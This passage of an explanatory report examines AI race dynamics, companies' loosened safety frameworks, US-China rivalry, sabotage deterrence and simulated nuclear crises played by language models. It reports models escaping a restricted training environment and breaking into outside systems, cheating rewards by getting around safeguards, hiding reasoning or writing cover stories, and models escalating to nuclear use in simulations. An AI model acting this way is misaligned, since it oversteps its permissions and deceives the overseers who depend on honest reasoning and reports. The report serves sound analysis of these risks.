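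The two sides may also disagree about q. Suppose that A puts it at 20% and B at 5%, with the same W, L and D as before. A would pause if B did. But B gains 5 by building while A pauses, so B builds, and A, expecting this, builds too. One optimist is enough to start the race, and so is A's mistaken belief that B is an optimist. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, and Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as an objective fact. Both groups leave differing beliefs to later work, but this is the most damaging objection to their optimism, since the United States and China have never agreed on an estimate. Because beliefs can differ, shared evidence about the danger could matter as much as the danger itself.

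AI companies have most often replied that a careful builder should win because otherwise a reckless one would. Tan calls this extra motive a saviour premium. If A's AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, B's has a 20% chance, and a disaster means a loss of 90, then winning is worth 9 more to A than the prize alone. Because the two risks differ, the loss from a disaster no longer cancels out, and a larger loss gives A a stronger reason to race. By this logic, even a serious accident could speed up the race by convincing each side that it had to keep the technology from the other.

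This argument again depends on B building. If B would pause, A should compare its own 10% risk with no risk. Both sides can also easily believe they are the more careful one, though at most one of them is.

Aschenbrenner has a better version, in which a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead likewise results in more precautions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that the plan also requires China to refrain from attacking before the United States reaches superintelligence, and then to accept American terms or be overthrown with bearable losses. The US government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that under President Trump.

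Defenders of racing can add that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI development also slows safety research. This is probably true to some extent. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Racing also does not speed up legislation or diplomacy.

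### Facts and values

Much of this dispute is about factual questions that nobody can answer well yet, such as how likely a disaster is, how much caution would reduce that risk, and how large a lead a country needs in order to dominate others. Whether China is racing is also a factual question, and there is some evidence about it. Rendall and colleagues note that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first, and that the United States has loosened its controls on selling China advanced chips, which would be strange behaviour in an all-out race. Alibaba's plans show that at least one large Chinese company has the ambition, but they are weaker evidence about the Chinese government and don't establish that it would refuse a deal.

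The relative sizes of W, L and D depend partly on values. Two presidents facing a rival that has stopped could agree that the risk is 5% and still choose differently. A president who thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good should build, because the threshold is 10%. If the other thinks it would be thirty times as bad, the threshold is about 3%, so that president should not build.

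Such differences can come from whose interests a leader considers. Someone who gives weight to future generations will usually see extinction as far worse than losing a contest between states. Commenters on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* raised two opposing considerations. Someone who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing may think that building it quickly would let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying, which could make W nearly as large as D. Someone who cares about the whole of the distant future may think that filling it with their own values would be as good as extinction would be bad.

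How bad it would be to lose the race depends on both facts and values. It is very uncertain what a victorious China or United States would do to the other. Whether living under a foreign dictatorship would be worse than a one-in-five chance that everyone dies is a matter of values. People disagreed about this during the Cold War, when the slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed one answer. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials may reason this way again and accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Those officials would be choosing for people in every other country, most of whom have no side in the race.

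## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

AI companies already make choices like these on other people's behalf, and they publish some of the rules they follow. Showing that competition has made a company less careful requires a documented change, a competitive motive for it, and some reason to think the company would not have made the change anyway. The last is the hardest to find because nobody can observe how the same company would act without rivals.

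The best sources on what AI companies have done under competitive pressure are their safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities each company tests for and the safeguards it will apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, and the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) show at least five changes that loosened a rule.

| Date | Change | Reason the company gave |
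|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic allows six months between full rounds of tests instead of three | Less frequent tests can be more thorough |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm |
| April 2025 | OpenAI may relax a safeguard if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection | The rival's release would raise the risk anyway |
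| May 2025 | Anthropic's security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The few employees able to steal a model add little to the risk |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | A pause by one company might make the world less safe, among other reasons |

The companies cited competition for only two of these five changes, OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's dropped pause. Stated reasons can mislead, because a company that weakened a safeguard to keep up would rarely admit it, and one that found a safeguard too expensive might prefer to blame its rivals. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model. The timing looks convenient, but it doesn't show that rivals influenced the change.

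*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) put the revision's change on persuasion in its headline. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, so competition did not force every company to drop the subject. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews are weak evidence of haste by themselves, because OpenAI now starts with automated tests, which take less time.

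### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in *Anthropic drops safety pledge*, 2026).

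Anthropic (2026) gave a longer explanation when it announced the new version. Its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. Slower laboratory studies ended only after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic also said that governments had turned from safety towards competitiveness, and that some safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". A company without rivals would still have had ambiguous tests and an unattainable security standard, so it might have rewritten the policy too.

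Version 3.4, from July, puts more weight on rivals. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This writes into a company's rules the familiar argument that a careful builder should win because otherwise a reckless one would. Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before rivals had forced it to choose between keeping it and breaking it. This is good evidence that competition weakened a commitment, but not that competition has made Anthropic's models less safe.

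Anthropic may have been close to facing this choice. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but noted that it was getting harder to rule out a crossing with confidence. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk that its models were pursuing goals of their own.

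People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that outsiders could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to stop. A critic replies there that Anthropic employees had confirmed this impression more than a dozen times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers "competitive pressures" an oversimplified but not wrong explanation for the change, and credits the company for withdrawing the promise openly instead of quietly breaking it later.

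Being open about breaking or withdrawing a promise doesn't undo the damage to trust. Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. In a stag hunt, each side pauses only if it expects the other to, so a broken or withdrawn promise makes the next one less useful.

The new policy is stricter in some other ways. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and must admit when a model is dangerous even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. The company's board and a separate trust must approve any decision to go ahead in which the argument that others create the risk anyway plays a major part.

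Anthropic also lists its own plans alongside the measures it thinks the whole industry would need. For example, it thinks that once AI can automate AI research, every frontier company should be able to make a strong case that even spies from leading states could not use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, but does not guarantee that this will be enough. The gap between the two lists roughly shows what Anthropic will not promise while it has rivals, although it could not carry out some of the measures even if it had none.

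### Promises that depend on rivals

All three companies have made their safeguards depend partly on what others do. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another frontier developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Its promise to pause therefore had an exception more than a year before the company dropped the promise. In February 2025, Google DeepMind warned in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

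OpenAI followed in April with a clause that lets it relax a safeguard only if another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and that a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. An attacker can try both models, and if the two sets of safeguards fail independently, the attacker succeeds 50.5% of the time. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to stop only 60%, it would still be more protective than the rival, but the attacker would succeed 70% of the time, so the condition about overall risk should rule this out. If the rival's model answers every dangerous request that OpenAI's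 would, the attacker succeeds 50% of the time either way, and OpenAI could relax its safeguards. The decision depends on how much the two sets of safeguards overlap, which OpenAI would have to judge for itself while it had a commercial interest in the answer.

Anthropic's conditional promises apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or would roughly double the pace of AI progress.

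| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals with such models can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

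These promises to delay if no rival is close are the best available reason to think that the company would have kept more of its old commitment without competition. They resemble Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the size of a team's lead limits the precautions it can take. But they commit the company to little, because a company will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is about to catch up.

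The table leaves out a close race against a careless rival, the most dangerous case in many of the models. Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause in that case.

Conditional promises can help several companies sustain a pause, since each knows that its own restraint will bring some restraint from the others, but they don't start one. If every company waits for proof that the others are careful, they may all keep waiting, much as two players who copy each other's last move keep repeating whatever they did first.

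### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that a company can slow down during a race. In July, one of its unreleased models got into outside systems during an internal hacking test. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in OpenAI's framework.

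OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September another model escaped from a restricted training environment, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links a further pause to that escape. By November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. It had also let in assessors from four outside organisations, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

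OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, it makes up an overhead of that size in about seven weeks. A company with a comfortable lead can absorb that delay, but in a close race it could decide who comes first. OpenAI says that its pause also hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

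OpenAI slowed down after an accident despite competition, but it also had selfish reasons to do so. A model that breaks into other companies' systems exposes its developer to lawsuits and lost customers. It is harder for a competing company to slow down because of a danger that nobody has seen yet, or one that would mostly harm others.

OpenAI was also late by its own standard. In April 2025, it had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still working on the update when Astra approached that level in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for the model's release. OpenAI did not attribute the framework's delay to competition, and rapid progress could have made a company without rivals late too.

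### Withheld models

Anthropic held back a product without having had such an accident. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. A company that cared only about sales would have sold it more widely. Holding it back was probably easier because Anthropic was ahead. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. The limited release was also good publicity, because it made the model seem powerful. Two months later Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

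By November, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release their strongest models at all. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people who knew of these debates. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the stronger models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

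Some of the employees' worries are technical. Reinforcement learning makes models more capable but also better at cheating to earn a reward, for instance by getting around a safeguard. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story. The employees also fear that competition will lead executives to choose profit over safety.

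An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up some revenue, but it can still use the model to build the next one. Rivals who suspect this still have as much reason to hurry, and they know less about how far behind they are. Outsiders also have less chance to find the model's faults. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has already analysed.

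Mills's report is strong evidence that many employees are worried, but weaker evidence about what executives will do. The sources are anonymous, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a reporter. So far, the sources are describing unreleased models.

Investors can now press Anthropic to move faster by selling its shares when it delays. The company went public on 19 November, five days before the report, in an offering that the Associated Press put at about $81 billion. Buyers had some warning of possible delays, because Amodei had already written about the need to pace AI development and, as Mills notes, returned to the theme when the company went public. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week and later recovered, but two weeks of trading is too little to tell whether investors will change what Anthropic releases.

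### Whether rivalry can raise standards

Anthropic hoped that its original policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. There is some evidence that it did. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies added filters like its own against biological weapons. Anthropic's voluntary policy then helped to shape laws that apply to its rivals, as California, New York and the European Union began to require such frameworks from frontier developers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

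Imitation can lower standards as easily as it raises them. Anthropic added its footnote about careless rivals in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI had their own conditions by April 2025. In 2026, the race to the top did not stop Anthropic from abandoning its promise to pause, which was the strictest commitment. The companies may have copied each other, or they may all have reacted to the same political climate.

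By 2025, AI companies were poorly prepared for the extreme risks of future AI, according to grades from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Grey and Segerie (2025) reproduce the grades in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Of the seven companies graded, Anthropic came first with a D, Google DeepMind got a D minus, and the other five failed.

Customers give AI companies one reason to compete on safety, but they pay mainly for safety that protects them. A bank will pay extra for a model that doesn't leak its data or invent figures. It has much less reason to pay for a lower risk of a worldwide disaster, because it would get only a tiny part of the benefit and its competitors would benefit without paying.

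A promise of caution can also slow rivals directly. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals respond to one firm's credible commitment by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off. Tullock's contest illustrates how large this effect might be. With a prize of 100, two firms each spend 25 on speed and expect a net gain of 25. If one firm commits to spending only 16, the other does best to spend 24. The careful firm then wins 40% of the time and expects a net gain of 24. It gives up 1, while the two firms together free 10 units for safety. The promise is worthwhile for the careful firm if it values the extra safety at more than 1. But nine of the ten units come from the careful firm, so in this example its rival slows down only slightly.

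The companies have also asked for rules that would bind everyone. In its policy, Anthropic supports giving outside bodies the power to decide whether any frontier developer's safety case is good enough. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI later proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with safety checks at each step, and argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind.

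Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support regulation because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. These calls can also be read cynically, since rules can burden smaller competitors and a company risks little by asking for a law it doesn't expect to pass. OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet specify the exact threshold or how to pass the first check, so it's unclear how much speed the company would give up.

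### A survey of 272 experts

Specialists outside these companies take the danger from competition seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

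For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Competitive dynamics" meant a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. If organisations and governments took no new measures, its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of a catastrophic outcome, or 7% with practical, affordable countermeasures.

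The proportional fall is 58% for competitive dynamics, compared with about 44% for dangerous capabilities and 43% for weapons and cyberattacks, the other two top risks. The experts seem to think that racing is easier to fix than many other dangers. However, Saeri and colleagues described the countermeasures in only one sentence, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

"Catastrophic" also covers a wide range of outcomes, including more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. The financial threshold is less than the AI industry is projected to spend on computing power in a month. An expert who expected a market crash and one who expected a pandemic could have given the same answer.

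The experts are also not a neutral sample. Some volunteered, and they rated only the risks in their own fields, which may especially worry them. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. When everyone on the panel could pick any three risks as their greatest concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. The ratings are useful evidence of what specialists believe, but the experts were not reporting on what any company had done.

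## Rivalry between states and the risk of escalation

A company that falls behind in a race loses customers, but a state that fears falling behind can also go to war.

### The United States and China in late 2026

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". China's government has set different but also ambitious goals. In 2017 its State Council aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 it added targets for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A country can pursue those targets without racing for superintelligence, although a government secretly racing for it might publish much the same plan.

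Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which many electronics makers need, but after the two presidents met, it suspended them for a year. That December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% cut. Suspicion has persisted despite these concessions. Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, his science adviser wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

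Both governments dismissed calls for a slowdown before Xi Jinping's return visit in September. ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, calling the American debate "fear-mongering". Some in China saw the calls as an attempt to protect the American lead. On the same day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

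At his summit with Trump, Xi urged that AI stay under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) describes the two countries as also holding their first AI dialogue, although their officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Xi said the two sides would build a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026).

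On 26 September, the day the two governments announced the channel, Trump ruled out closer cooperation on AI. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) also reported his refusal in October. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi again asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

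These positions are compatible with an incident channel, because one government can warn another about a malfunction without sharing any technology. But Trump's reasoning is the opposite of that in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a large lead lets the leader take precautions. Xi's appeals don't prove restraint either, since coordination tends to benefit the side that is behind.

### Less time to decide

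Rivalry can make a war more likely even if neither side wants one. One reason is that faster decisions leave less time to catch false alarms. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors and judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Suppose a serious false alarm happens once a year, and officers catch 99% of them when they have half an hour but only 90% when they have three minutes. Over ten years, the chance that they miss at least one rises from 10% to 65%.

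Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and could lead states to hand nuclear launch decisions to machines. Several nuclear states have given assurances that humans will stay in charge. But the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to automate part of a retaliatory launch, and Rendall and colleagues expect automation to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. A state has reason to want weapons that can fire without its leaders if it fears that a first strike could kill them.

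AI could also give commanders more time to think by sorting through warnings faster than a human staff can. But if both sides use the minutes saved to act sooner, each forces the other to speed up, and neither gains any time to think.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of speed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a Palantir targeting system with AI features, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

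Nobody has publicly established why the school was hit. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

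A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but each approval could have taken longer. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes per target, and planners can prepare target lists long before a war. If the school was on an old list, haste didn't cause the original mistake. Speed would then matter only if a slower campaign would have given someone time to check the list against newer information.

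New rules on autonomous weapons might not cover systems that recommend targets to a person who has little time to disagree, because the rules may apply only to weapons that select and attack targets on their own. On 21 November governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing the rules after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft them, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding.

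### Misjudged strength and preventive war

Both sides lose something by fighting a war, so two states that agree on their chances of winning can usually find a settlement that both prefer. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon used this point to ask why states sometimes fight anyway. Suppose two states are in a dispute over something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. If both put their chances at 50%, each expects 40 from a war, so both would do better with any split that gives each side more than 40.

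Now suppose that each side thinks it has a 65% chance of winning. Each expects 55 from a war, and no split of 100 can give 55 to both. In this example, no peaceful settlement can give both sides what they expect from war once their two estimates add up to more than 120%.

AI makes such errors more likely because it is much harder to count than missiles or planes. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival has already broken into its networks. Intentions are also hard to read, which makes the security dilemma worse. From the outside, a data centre training a model to design drugs may look the same as one training a model to attack computer networks.

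Two states that agree about their relative strength today may still fight if they expect it to change. Suppose they are competing for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. One state's chance of winning will fall from 50% to 20% as its rival develops better AI. If it fights now, it can expect 40 on average. If it waits, the rival will be able to expect 70 from a war and will therefore leave it no more than 30, so the weakening state does better by attacking now. The rival would like to promise it a larger share later, but will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. In this example, the weakening state does better by attacking whenever it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 20 percentage points.

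Nuclear weapons change this calculation by making war far more destructive. If a war would do 60 in damage to each side, attacking now would leave the weakening state with −10, and it would do better to give up everything in dispute. The risk of a preventive war between nuclear powers therefore depends largely on whether AI could make their weapons useless. Some analysts worry that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. Fearon doubts this, because he expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But as Rendall and colleagues point out, an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

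AI could also help keep the peace. Better monitoring would bring the two sides' estimates closer together, and a reliable way to make binding commitments would let a rising state keep its promise. These benefits depend on both sides trusting the tools, which they may not do if one side built them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could keep a state from seeking dominance through AI. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers will not attack each other because both would be destroyed. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI states.

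Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that superintelligence in one state's hands would threaten the survival of the others, because that state might use it to dominate them or might lose control of it. Rivals would therefore take large risks to stop a project to build it. The three also think that rivals could stop it, because training a frontier model takes huge data centres that are hard to hide and easy to damage. A rival could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, move on to attacks on power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. They conclude that a state that knew its rivals were willing and able to do this would not try to build superintelligence.

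The threat of sabotage deters a state only if the sabotage is likely enough to succeed. Suppose that a successful bid is worth 100 to a state and that a foiled one leaves it 20 worse off. The bid is worthwhile unless the chance of being stopped is above 83%. To stop it, a rival has to detect the project, decide to act and then succeed. If each step has a 90% chance, the chance of all three is 73%, and the state goes ahead. At 95% each, it is 86%, which is just enough to deter the state.

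Critics have attacked the detection step most. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states would struggle to observe each other's progress. Satellites can spot a large building and its power supply but not a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American observers with a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones and reportedly took much less computing power to train. Spies inside a company could learn more, but a fast enough breakthrough might leave their government no time to act.

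The rival must also decide which projects to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about AI that does AI research with little human involvement, because it could improve very quickly. But automation is a matter of degree, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that its early stages may already be under way, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. Neither side can easily tell when ordinary commercial work becomes a bid for dominance.

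A vague threshold leads to false alarms. Suppose that 5% of large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that a rival's intelligence service flags 90% of those bids but also 10% of ordinary projects. About two-thirds of the flagged projects would then be ordinary. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms to 1%, only 17% of flagged projects would be ordinary. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want more transparency and AI-assisted inspections, but a government that believes in its own lead has little desire to open its data centres to them.

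The most serious objection to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is that an attack could escalate. Under mutual assured destruction, each side retaliates only if the other attacks first, so both can wait. Under MAIM, a state has to attack before its rival finishes its AI project, and waiting gives the rival time to bury its data centres, spread them out or copy the model. The state therefore has a reason to strike early, when evidence about the project is weakest. The victim might regard the loss of a data centre as an act of war, or mistake a covert intrusion for the start of a larger attack.

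Iran's nuclear programme is an imperfect precedent. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz. Iran did not start a war over it, which supports the idea that rivals can tolerate some sabotage. But the sabotage delayed the programme without deterring Iran, which replaced the machines and built more. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the site. Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

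Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that these dangers exist whether or not anyone adopts their plan, since states can already sabotage each other. That is a good reason to agree on limits in advance, such as building data centres away from cities and making clear which steps would provoke which attacks, but a weaker reason to rely on sabotage for stability.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

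*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reports the earliest well-known experiment on how language models handle international conflict. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed some tendency to escalate, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. The most extreme was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. These models are now long out of date.

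In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

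The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Each action had a hidden number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for all-out nuclear war. Tactical nuclear use started at 450 and threats of strategic strikes at 850. The table shows how often each model reached these levels.

| Model | 450 or above | 850 or above | 1000 | Games won against other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 8 of 12 |
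| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 4 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 6 of 12 |

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached level 450. Payne reports this as tactical nuclear use, but the true rate of use may be lower because some of the higher levels are only threats, such as the strategic threat at 850. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the simulation's random accidents pushed GPT-5.2 to it twice from a lower level.

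None of the models made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions. Nuclear threats rarely worked as deterrents, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one, and its median peak escalation level rose from 175 to 900. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack just before time ran out. With only 12 games, a win-loss split that lopsided would happen by chance about 6% of the time, and the deadline games also had different storylines. Still, the result is a good reason not to certify a model as restrained after testing it in only one kind of crisis.

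### Why the simulations may mislead

Payne's scoring rewards escalation. In each turn, the side that chooses the more aggressive action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gets far enough ahead wins at once. A model that answers a nuclear strike with restraint therefore usually loses territory. A win ends the game, so a side that wins with a nuclear strike faces no retaliation, though the prospect of retaliation is the main deterrent for real leaders. All-out war leads to mutual destruction only if both sides choose it in the same turn.

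The prompts also encouraged risk-taking. One leader's profile described a dramatic gambler with a high tolerance for risk, so a model that played the part well would look reckless. Some scenarios included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again.

Different models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules do not explain everything. In a scenario about a threatened alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic threats within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Neither side gains much ground if both hold back, so two restrained players can keep the peace even in this game.

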